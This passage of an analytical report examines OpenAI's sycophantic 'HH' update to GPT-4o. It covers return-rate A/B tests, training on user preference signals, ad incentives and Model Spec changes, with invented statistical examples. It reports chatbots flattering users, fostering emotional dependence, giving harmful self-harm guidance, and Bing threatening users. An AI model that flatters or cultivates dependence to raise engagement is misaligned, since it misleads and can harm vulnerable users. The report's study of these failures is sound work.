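Mowshowitz argues that when a version feels wrong and no one can explain why, the company should delay the release until it knows the reason. It may then decide to go ahead anyway. He would give the testers a collective veto, so anyone who wanted to release a version over their objections would have to persuade them first.

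A veto would give a few people's taste great influence over a product that hundreds of millions use, and it could delay real improvements for the sake of a preference. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised a more flexible approach. It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, weighing measurements and impressions together, and would block a launch on impressions alone if necessary. Mowshowitz accepts that this is a form of veto, though he was astonished that such warnings could not already block a release.

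In April, OpenAI could also have taken the less drastic step of delaying the update while staff worked out what felt wrong and tested for it. Checking conversations for flattery or running one of the public tests would have taken some time, but no one has described an emergency that the update fixed. The case for trusting measurements is a good reason not to abandon a model because of a hunch, but a much weaker reason not to investigate the hunch.

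Commercial pressure might help explain why the company did not wait. Georgetown Law, citing the Financial Times, notes that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing by April 2025. But its brief does not show that this affected HH, and the people who raised doubts were not part of the safety testing as OpenAI describes it.

### Older warnings inside OpenAI

Some employees had worried about emotionally compelling chatbots long before HH. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI supplied a language model to Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions. Adler recalled that some mentioned "managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies".

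Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees then debated in memos and on Slack whether to let Replika use the technology. Krueger and others thought it was risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

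Krueger told the Times that "training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks". She said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Krueger's statement is good evidence that people at OpenAI had recognised the general danger years before the April 2025 decision, but it is not evidence about how the company made that decision. The concerns that the Times describes her raising date from the Replika period, and she does not say that anyone predicted what HH would do. She also refers to *training* chatbots to keep people coming back, not to choosing between finished versions.

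In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, threatened some users and told a Times columnist that it loved him, and OpenAI staff again discussed how such models might manipulate people. In 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. The voice mode led to the study with MIT from which OpenAI's safety researchers got the idea of break reminders.

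In the MIT Media Lab's excerpts from their article, Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that this idea "fell by the wayside". They do not report that anyone rejected it. Some colleagues' doubts about the study may have stopped the proposal, or the researchers, who were unsure how hard to push for it, may not have pushed.

The doubts had some basis, since the study could not show that heavy use had caused people's problems. But a reminder to take a break takes little work to add and is easy to remove, so it needs less evidence than a difficult or permanent change would. OpenAI could also have tested the reminder on a random group of users to find out whether it helped, without first settling the argument about the original study.

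OpenAI did not always prefer data to intuition. It gave HH's good numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, but when it considered break reminders, some employees distrusted the safety researchers' data. Both cases involved concerns about harm that the company was poorly equipped to detect, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025, and ChatGPT now suggests a break during long sessions.

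## What has OpenAI said about measuring whether users return?

In the 4 August 2025 post that introduced break reminders, OpenAI explained what it wanted ChatGPT to achieve and why it tracked whether people came back. Its first statement about HH, on 29 April, the day after the rollback began, had been vaguer. OpenAI said then that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

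OpenAI did not define long-term satisfaction. It could ask people a month later whether ChatGPT's advice had worked out, but that would be slow and many people wouldn't answer. Counting returning users is much easier, and dissatisfied users do tend to leave. The promise is therefore no reason to think that OpenAI would rely less on return rates after HH, and it may have relied on them more. The company also did not say whether the extra weight would apply to reward signals in training, the choice between finished versions, or both.

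### The company's words from August 2025 to March 2026

In the August post, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because it said this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to". According to the post, less time in the product was often a sign that ChatGPT had worked. OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback since the spring and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details of either.

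Turley, who had overseen the April update, helped to write this post. Heath interviewed him a week or two later in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, for The Verge's podcast Decoder (unrelated to the news site The Decoder). Turley said the one point he had really wanted to make was that "our goal was not to keep you in the product". OpenAI had just tried to retire GPT-4o, and Heath read him comments from users who said they had lost their only friend. Turley replied that he had not wanted to build this type of thing into ChatGPT, and called it a side effect that OpenAI should take seriously and study.

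Heath also asked why OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back when its usage figures looked good without it. Turley said that making "very near-term, metrics-driven decisions" usually ruins a product, and that data might not show how the most committed users felt. OpenAI changed course in August despite good figures, whereas in April it had given good figures more weight than its own testers' doubts. However, it made the August change for users whose attachment to the model worried Turley.

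In the Times investigation that November, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company was building ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She then repeated the August sentence about returning users almost word for word, but left out the daily, weekly and monthly periods. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company describes its aim as "healthy engagement", a phrase they attribute to OpenAI and not to Wong personally. The article does not explain how healthy engagement differs from unhealthy engagement.

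Turley endorsed retention most strongly in his March 2026 interview with BG2Pod. He first said there was no single thing OpenAI could optimise for, but when the host asked him to divide 100 points among measures such as users, subscribers and retention, he gave all 100 to long-term retention. If enough people come back after three months, he argued, "you're really solving their problems", and revenue follows.

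In the same interview, Turley said that OpenAI had methodically addressed user feedback in its recent updates, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and that "obviously that shows up in our retention as well". This was the closest he came to linking retention to particular versions of the model. His remark indicates that OpenAI looks at retention when it judges an update, but it does not show that retention decided which version to release.

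### What the statements leave open

OpenAI and the head of ChatGPT have both said publicly that the company tracks whether people return and treats this as a sign of usefulness, so a writer can report this without relying on anonymous sources. But none of these statements mentions the A/B test of HH. The claim that HH did better on daily return still depends on the four employees who spoke to the Times.

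OpenAI's statements also leave out how much a return rate counts. "Pay attention to" could describe a number that executives glance at once a month or one that decides a launch. If OpenAI only required, for example, that a candidate not lower the return rate by more than half a percentage point, a flattering version would gain nothing by bringing extra people back. If OpenAI instead released the finalist with the highest rate, every extra returning user would count in that version's favour. Both policies fit the company's words.

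OpenAI has not said which policy it follows, what thresholds it uses or who decides when measures conflict. The period over which it measures returns is also unclear. The August post mentions days, weeks and months, and Turley prefers three months, but a company that wants to release an update within weeks cannot wait three months for a test result. For an ordinary update, it would have to measure returns over a shorter period and hope that the result predicts the longer-term return rate.

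### Does returning show that ChatGPT is useful?

Put together from the August post and Turley's interviews, OpenAI's argument runs as follows:

1. People come back to a product that is useful to them.
2. OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, and people keep subscribing only if ChatGPT keeps helping them, so the company's interests match theirs.
3. When people return, it is therefore a sign that they are benefiting.

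The first premise is mostly true. ChatGPT has plenty of competitors, and someone who finds it useless will probably stop opening it. But the conclusion also requires that people come back because ChatGPT helps them. They might instead return because it flatters them, because they have come to depend on it, or because leaving is a nuisance. Turley told BG2Pod that personalisation, through which ChatGPT learns about a user over time, had materially changed how people come back. Personalisation can improve the answers, but it also means that a person who switches to a competitor has to start again with a chatbot that has no information about them.

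OpenAI acknowledged in the August post that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of "delusion or emotional dependency". Someone who depends emotionally on a chatbot is likely to open it every day, and a return rate does not distinguish that person from someone who gets daily help with bookkeeping.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 and found "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" in 0.15% of users. That would be about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Even if all of them returned only because of this attachment, they would add at most 0.15 percentage points to the overall return rate.

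This partly supports OpenAI, because such a small group could not explain a large difference between two versions. But a return rate would also do little to protect that group, since the overall figure would hardly move even if OpenAI made all 1.2 million people much better or worse off. The estimate is for GPT-5, and the share may have been higher for GPT-4o. It also doesn't cover the many people who enjoy a compliment but feel no special attachment to ChatGPT. Experiments would be needed to find out whether flattery brings them back.

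The second premise, about subscriptions, is more convincing about time spent than about benefit to users. A subscriber pays the same flat monthly fee for ten minutes a day as for five hours, and the longer use takes up more of OpenAI's scarce computing power. Turley therefore had good grounds for telling Heath that the company had no particular incentive to maximise the time people spent. But OpenAI keeps earning money from anyone who doesn't cancel, including people who stay because they have become dependent on ChatGPT. Some of the people who protested most strongly about losing GPT-4o wanted to keep paying for access to it.

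In August 2025, Turley put the number of subscribers at about 20 million. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, so fewer than 3% were paying. He described the rest as "a funnel" for future paid products. Each time nonpaying users returned, OpenAI had another chance to sell them a subscription, whether or not the visit had helped them.

### Time spent, advertising and the incentive to return

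OpenAI usually responds to worries about dependence by saying that it does not try to maximise time in the product. Time spent is relevant, since the people with the worst outcomes in its study with MIT were those who used ChatGPT most. But someone who consults a chatbot for two minutes before every decision may depend on it heavily while spending little time on it. OpenAI could keep its promise about time and still choose the version that brings the most people back.

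Turley's preference for three-month retention is a better answer. If people soon tire of flattery, as Kelsey Piper guessed when HH came out, it might raise the return rate for a few days but not for three months. Dependence takes time to develop, so it would probably raise the rate more over the longer period. Measuring over three months would therefore help OpenAI discount novelty, but it could also make a product that people depend on look even better.

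The company's business has also changed since it made the subscription argument. In August 2025 Turley told Heath that ChatGPT was free and people who liked it could subscribe. "There's no other angle there," he said, though he declined to rule out advertising. Five months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that it would test ads in the United States for adults on the free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The more expensive plans would stay free of ads. The executive Fidji Simo wrote in the announcement, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." She also promised that ads would not influence answers and that OpenAI would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

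OpenAI planned to put the ads at the bottom of answers, so every extra answer would create another possible ad slot. A free user who returns daily would then be more valuable to OpenAI than one who returns weekly, even if both make only short visits. The promise about time does not address this incentive. Subscription pricing may also change. Turley told BG2Pod that an unlimited plan might make no more sense than unlimited electricity, and that he would be very surprised if pricing stayed the same. If OpenAI began to charge by usage, it would earn more from heavy use, which would remove the best reason to believe it has no interest in encouraging heavy use.

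A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought OpenAI's promise about time spent looked the hardest to keep of the promises it had made about ads. Gizmodo pointed out that such a statement isn't binding and that it was unclear whether OpenAI had lived up to it. Both points are fair, but neither is evidence that OpenAI has broken the promise.

*OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* reports a stronger accusation from Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the ads. Hitzig wrote that the company was already trying to increase its daily active users and was "likely" doing so by making the model flatter people more. However, Hitzig attributed this to press reporting, and the word "likely" shows that the part about flattery is an inference, so this is not separate confirmation from inside the company.

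In reply, OpenAI can cite "No other objectives", a section it added to the Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents that section as a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. The section limits what a model may try to do in a conversation. For example, it would forbid ChatGPT from steering someone towards a more expensive plan for OpenAI's sake. But even if a model follows this rule, OpenAI can still choose to release it because people returned to it more often in an A/B test.

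### Has OpenAI changed how it decides on releases?

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and said that behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality flaws, could block a launch even if A/B results were good. It also promised better A/B tests and an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates first. It said it would announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

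The last promise is the easiest to check, and OpenAI has partly kept it. Its release notes now cover small changes, such as an edit to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt in January 2026. But the four entries about the tone and style of Instant models between January and mid-March list no known limitations. OpenAI also disclosed some changes late. On 4 February, it said that on 10 January it had shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time on the Standard and Light settings, because users preferred faster responses, and had accidentally shortened it on the Extended setting too. The notes have no January entry about any of these changes.

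It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a behaviour problem has ever blocked a launch, because they never see the versions OpenAI holds back. In June 2025 the company withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring had detected more content flags. This shows that OpenAI will reverse an update when it sees a warning sign after release. It doesn't show that the new checks before release work, and if anything they missed this problem.

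A case from March 2026 is closer to the original complaint about HH, which the Times described as too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and 13 days later announced an update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", giving "You'll never believe…" as one example. Such phrases invite the user to send another message. OpenAI evidently regarded them as a fault and corrected it quickly, which fits its claim that it isn't trying to hold people's attention. But it had released the model with the fault, so it had either missed the problem or not considered it serious enough to delay the release.

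The clearest published sign of a new check is a method OpenAI described in June 2026, in which a candidate model answers past conversations again before its release. There is also some evidence that the models themselves improved. Turley told Heath that GPT-5 was "much less sycophantic". OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but outside researchers found progress on related problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Wong responded that OpenAI had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations.

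The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the earlier study also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. One remaining weakness was its response to people who felt addicted to chatbots. This is awkward for OpenAI, which treats users' return as a sign of usefulness, because those people are among the most likely to come back. It is also unclear from the results how OpenAI improved the model. It may have blocked a bad candidate, trained the model differently, or done both.

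In October 2025, OpenAI also added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It has the highest level of authority in the document, so neither users nor developers can override it.

A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document was now organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is a more demanding standard than whether users return. A model could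 meet it and still get fewer visits, because someone who learned to handle a problem alone might need ChatGPT less often.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also quotes a passage from the new text saying that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when they most need its abilities. Under the new text, the model should also consider how users might respond if they had more information or thought for longer. For example, it can point out that a person might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the person will eventually want as their decision. This is the same distinction between immediate reactions and longer-term interests that OpenAI said it had neglected in April 2025.

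Mowshowitz found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. Flattery is often a difficult case, because the user may sincerely want the praise and may partly deserve it.

Even a perfect Model Spec would not show how a candidate model scored on a sycophancy test or whether a poor score delayed its release. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that strong evaluations had to back them up. For major launches, it describes its safety testing in public documents called system cards. A writer researching how OpenAI tested a particular model for sycophancy can start with that model's card and ask the company separately whether the result could have stopped the launch.

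## What did reporters find about user signals and daily-use targets?

The Times mostly reported on how OpenAI chose HH from several finished versions. In a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported more about how the company had trained GPT-4o. OpenAI had shifted towards user signals, meaning data from users' reactions rather than professionals' evaluations of the chatbot's answers. According to the Journal, this shift greatly increased daily use and helped make the model sycophantic. A week before the article appeared, Altman had asked staff to make better use of the same kind of data.

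### Training on choices between two answers

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. In passages that the blogger ziyunli quotes from the Journal's online edition, people involved in training say this happened millions of times a day. OpenAI turned the choices into a signal for training GPT-4o, a method staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". In February 2026, the Journal published another article on the subject, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*. That article describes the paired answers as only slightly different and mentions "millions" of comparisons without saying "a day", so the scale of the method is uncertain.

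OpenAI has not published how LUPO works. In the usual way of training on paired choices, a program learns to give each answer a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often people will pick one answer over the other:

chance that people choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose users pick a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time. The flattering answer then scores about 0.2 higher, which is a small lead. But training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, and if it fully optimises the score, the result is:

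new odds of a flattering answer = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

The setting β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour, and a smaller β allows more change. In an invented example, a model flatters people half the time and β is set at 0.1. A mild preference for flattery among users could then raise the odds of flattery from 1 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1, so the model would flatter people 88% of the time.

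Some evidence suggests that people tend to choose flattering answers. Georgetown Law cites research in which convincingly written sycophantic answers beat correct ones a noticeable share of the time. If Kelsey Piper's comparison with New Coke is right, paired choices may also exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because LUPO can put a flattering answer beside a plainer one.

### More daily use, but little gain in science or reasoning

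OpenAI tracked the effect on internal dashboards that showed daily active users. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that it was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump". The speaker meant that the effect was large, not just unlikely to be due to chance. The four employees who told the Times about HH did not say whether the effect they described was large or only statistically significant.

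The quotation doesn't settle that question, though, because it isn't about HH in particular. HH was the default model for about four days, while To Vima reports that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with helping cause big jumps in daily users in both 2024 and 2025. Using "wow" to describe HH's lead over the other candidates would conflate two different findings.

It is also unclear how much of the rise came from user signals. A dashboard of daily users counts everyone, including people who came because of a new feature or a news story. GPT-4o also differed from earlier models in ways other than its use of LUPO. The speaker mentioned statistical significance, which suggests an experiment. That would be better evidence, but the Journal gives no figure and doesn't describe a test.

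The same training did much less for the model's abilities. According to a passage that ziyunli quotes, prerelease versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests in areas like science or reasoning. The Times did report gains in mathematics, science and coding in GG, the version from March 2025, but an update combines many changes, and those gains presumably came from other changes.

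Some staff had warned that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because GPT-4o had been such a success with users. The Journal does not report how many people gave this warning, when, or to whom. It is still more specific than the other known warnings, because the staff objected to a training method before OpenAI had finished using it. Gretchen Krueger's concerns from the Replika period were about chatbots that keep people coming back, and Model Behavior thought that one finished version felt off. The word "overusing" also suggests that the staff accepted some use of the signals.

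### How OpenAI explained the sycophancy

OpenAI's May 2025 explanation concerned a different user signal, a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed this reward had helped weaken its primary reward signal. Adding new signals can reduce the primary signal's influence even if no one lowers its weight. For example, if the primary signal carries 8 of the 10 points in a score and engineers add new signals worth 6 points, its share falls from 80% to 50%.

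OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can also favour more agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

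The Journal's account implies that users' choices had been shaping GPT-4o long before April 2025. OpenAI's post could easily give the impression that training on users' reactions began that month, because it described the thumbs signal as additional and mentioned choices between two answers only as something OpenAI measured in A/B tests. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI also listed "do users like them" among the things its reward signals took into account. The longer history matters because GG, a version from March, was also too flattering, and a reward that first appeared in the April update cannot explain that. LUPO could, though it need not be the whole explanation, since small open models already showed most of their sycophancy before any training on preferences.

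### How training and selection could combine

The Journal's article and the Times's are easy to merge into a single claim that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to bring people back. The reports in fact describe several kinds of data with different uses:

| What users did | How OpenAI used it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between two answers | To train GPT-4o; to judge candidates in A/B tests | ziyunli, quoting the Journal, on training; OpenAI on tests |
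| Clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down | To train the April 2025 update; to judge candidates in A/B tests | OpenAI |
| Came back daily | To compare candidates, including HH, in an A/B test | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Used ChatGPT on a given day | To follow the product's growth on dashboards | Schechner and colleagues |

The Journal reported that OpenAI used users' reactions to change the model, and that daily use was a measure of what happened afterwards. According to the Times, however, OpenAI used daily return rates to help decide which finished model to release.

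Training on what users like and selecting versions by return rate could reinforce each other. Suppose the current version flatters people in 20% of its answers. OpenAI trains several candidates with more weight on what users like, and they flatter people in 25% to 45% of answers, averaging 35%. If the company picked one at random, flattery would rise by 15 percentage points on average, all because of training. If flattery also brings people back, and OpenAI picks the candidate with the highest return rate, it may well pick the one at 45%, which adds another 10 points. If flattery doesn't affect whether people return, selecting by return rate adds no further flattery on average.

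Using similar data for training and testing also makes the A/B test a weaker check. A model trained on users' clicks and choices will tend to do well when the company tests it on the same kinds of signals. Return rates are a little more independent, because a person can like an answer and still not come back.

None of these accounts says that OpenAI used the return rate as a reward in training. That would be harder than using clicks, because a return is harder to trace to a single answer. Someone who comes back on Tuesday may have read thirty answers on Monday, and may be coming back because an essay is due on Wednesday. Meta's classifier for predicting returns suggests one way around this problem, but there is no report that OpenAI trained a model with anything similar.

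Usage may still have affected training indirectly. If engineers kept LUPO because GPT-4o was popular, the model's popularity influenced which rewards OpenAI used, even though popularity itself was never a reward. The Journal's reporting supports the claim that OpenAI kept training on user signals after the model proved popular.

### The "Code Orange" of October 2025

The pressure to increase use continued after OpenAI withdrew HH. In October 2025, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all of OpenAI's employees. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he also said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

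A target for daily active users can also create pressure to raise the return rate. Imagine that ChatGPT has 100 million users a day, 60 million of whom also used it the day before, for a return rate of 60%. The other 40 million are new or have been away. If that 40 million stayed the same, reaching a target of 105 million would take 65 million returning users, a return rate of 61.9%, about two percentage points higher. Even a half-point increase, to 60.5%, would eventually add about 1.3% to daily users. A small difference in return rate between two candidates in an A/B test can therefore look valuable to a manager with such a target.

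The 5% target is relevant because Turley wanted more people to use the product each day and thought that a model which flattered people less was failing to connect with them. However, the Times does not link the target to the choice of any particular model, and it was set about six months after HH, so it cannot explain the choice of HH. OpenAI could also have pursued the target through advertising, faster answers or new features.

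Altman had meanwhile concluded that OpenAI could safely make ChatGPT friendlier again. In mid-October, he said on social media that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could soon choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Unlike making every answer warmer, this lets people who prefer a cooler assistant have one. But it protects people less well if those most at risk from a flattering chatbot are also the most likely to choose it.

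### The "code red" of December 2025

On Monday 1 December, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and asking for more work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Google had released Gemini 3 the month before. Altman wanted OpenAI to set aside other projects, including the video generator Sora, for eight weeks.

Schechner and colleagues report that Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They interpret this as "turning up the crank" on a controversial source of training data. In their account, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it.

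The quoted words are less definite than that. "Better use" could mean training more on clicks, filtering out clicks that reward flattery, or giving more weight to what users think a month later. The reporters had sources inside the company and may have had good grounds for their reading. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, an article for the science and technology site Futurism, goes further and writes that OpenAI was doubling down on user feedback even if that made its models more sycophantic. In the published excerpts of the memo, Altman does not say that he accepted more sycophancy as a tradeoff.

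The memo also did not clearly reverse what OpenAI had promised after HH. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It promised to change how it used feedback, but did not say it would stop training on feedback.

The memo's priorities included user signals and personalisation, although user feedback and memory were among the April changes that OpenAI suspected of making ChatGPT sycophantic. Personalisation relies on memory and, according to the Journal text that ziyunli quotes, allows ChatGPT to mirror a person's tone. By December OpenAI had committed to testing for sycophancy before each release, so these priorities did not have to cause the same problem, but they made the tests more important.

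Altman's memo also set a target unrelated to return rates, saying that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. LUPO trains a model to win that kind of contest. A company could climb the leaderboard by making its model's answers more accurate or more charming, and its rank would be weak evidence of whether people came back the next day.

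### Smarter models stopped lifting usage

Another report from December 2025, by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati in the technology news site The Information, helps explain why OpenAI was so interested in users' reactions. One employee said that in earlier years usage had surged whenever OpenAI made a big upgrade to the model behind ChatGPT. Several employees said that in 2025 improvements in the model's intelligence, and in the in-depth research and calculations it could do, no longer seemed to matter to most users.

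The Journal found that training on user signals had coincided with a big increase in daily use but had added little to scores in science or reasoning. Now higher intelligence was adding little to use. One plausible explanation is that most people ask a chatbot fairly easy questions. If the old model already wrote a decent cover letter, a new model that can also solve harder physics problems gives them no reason to visit more often, but they notice a change of tone in the first reply. This gives a company a commercial reason to work on personality even if it would prefer to work on reasoning.

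The Information's evidence consists of employees' impressions, and ChatGPT was still gaining users in 2025. In an early 2026 column in The Information, Palazzolo and Drew reported that growth had slowed after the release of GPT-5, which users had criticised for having a colder personality and for improving less in ability than they had expected. OpenAI's leaders, who had an obvious reason to give investors good news, told them that growth had recovered thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Those updates made the model both warmer and better at work tasks, so the recovery does not show that warmth alone attracts users.

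OpenAI eventually gave up GPT-4o, the model that had been so good for its usage figures. In public, it stressed that few people still chose the model. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials gave another reason in internal meetings, that the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm, To Vima reports. This is fairly weak evidence that usage did not override everything else, because by then OpenAI would lose little usage by dropping the model.

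### Usage and targets in 2026

OpenAI missed its goal of reaching 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. ChatGPT had about 910 million early in 2026. In February, Altman told employees that it was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. At that rate it would have passed 1 billion by April, but it was still only approaching that number in late July, according to figures OpenAI had shared internally, which Palazzolo and Woo reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. Growth from late February to the end of July averaged closer to 2% a month, so Altman was probably describing a short burst. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), a summary of an April Journal report, also mentions the rate at which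 subscribers were leaving as a continuing challenge.

On 31 July OpenAI announced that its models had more than 1 billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. By 29 September the company was reporting 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) from the Russian news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts its advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, which gives the company a larger financial interest in how often free users visit.

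These weekly totals cannot show whether OpenAI met Turley's 5% goal, which was for daily users. A weekly total counts someone who opens ChatGPT once that week the same as someone who uses it every day.

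## What does a higher return rate show about a model?

A large A/B test can show fairly reliably that one model version brings more people back than another. The company still has to work out why they returned and whether they benefited.

### An invented test

Suppose OpenAI gives ChatGPT's current version to 100,000 randomly chosen users and a candidate to another 100,000. All the numbers in this example are invented. In the first group 40.0% return the next day, and in the second 40.8% do. The standard error of the difference is:

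√(0.400 × 0.600 ÷ 100,000 + 0.408 × 0.592 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

The gap of 0.8 points is more than three and a half times the standard error. If the two versions were equally good at bringing people back, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 3,000 tests. The true difference is probably between 0.4 and 1.2 points, so the candidate almost certainly brings more people back.

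The 40.8% return rate doesn't show why the extra 800 people returned. They may have come back because the candidate fixed their spreadsheets, or because it called their business plans brilliant.

The 800 is also a net figure. The candidate might have attracted 2,000 people who would otherwise have stayed away and driven off 1,200 who would otherwise have returned. A version can therefore win the test even if it drives many people away.

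The company needs other data to explain a higher return rate. It could check a sample of conversations for flattery, or look at what the extra visitors used ChatGPT for. If most of them wanted personal advice and hardly any were debugging code, flattery would be a more likely explanation.

Choosing between several candidates adds a statistical problem. Suppose five candidates each go to 100,000 users, and all five have a true return rate of exactly 40%. Each group's result will differ a little from 40% by chance, with a standard error of about 0.155 points. The highest of five such results is, on average, 1.16 standard errors too high:

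1.16 × 0.155 ≈ 0.18 percentage points

The winner looks 0.18 points better than it is, although the five candidates are equally good. With 10,000 users per group, the exaggeration would be about 0.57 points. Comparing each candidate with the current version doesn't solve the problem. If none is better, there is about a 9% chance that at least one will seem to beat the current version by a statistically significant margin, compared with 2.5% for a single candidate.

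The usual remedy is to test the winner again on new users. The Times calls HH the standout in its A/B test but doesn't report whether OpenAI repeated the test.

### Rare harm in a large average

A big change for a few people barely changes an average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after OpenAI released GPT-5, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which is 70 in every 100,000.

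Suppose 70 people in the first group are in crisis, and a candidate version doubles that number to 140 in the second. Even if being in crisis made all 70 additional people return, or made all of them leave, the return rate would move by only 0.07 percentage points, about a third of its standard error. The company would need nearly 8 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. If being in crisis made people return more often, the change would also look like a small improvement.

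Counting the crises directly works much better. The table divides each change by its standard error, and a result of about 2 or more is unlikely to be due to chance:

| Users in each group | People in crisis | Change in crises ÷ standard error | Largest change in return rate ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 and 14 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 70 and 140 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 700 and 1,400 | 15.3 | 1.0 |

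If crises doubled, a direct count would almost certainly show it with 100,000 users per group. It probably wouldn't with 10,000, because chance could explain the difference between 7 crises and 14.

A direct count also depends on recognising a crisis reliably. If an automated classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the people who were fine, it would add about 1,000 false alarms to each group of 100,000. The company would then be comparing about 1,070 cases with 1,140, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would have to check the flagged conversations more carefully, which might mean having staff read some very private messages.

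OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab wrote in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary of their research, that a small group of users accounted for most emotional use of the chatbot, so the effects of that use might not show up in averages for the whole platform. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress when it tested HH, so adding more users to that test would not have helped it find such cases.

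### Why Bing preferred repeat visits

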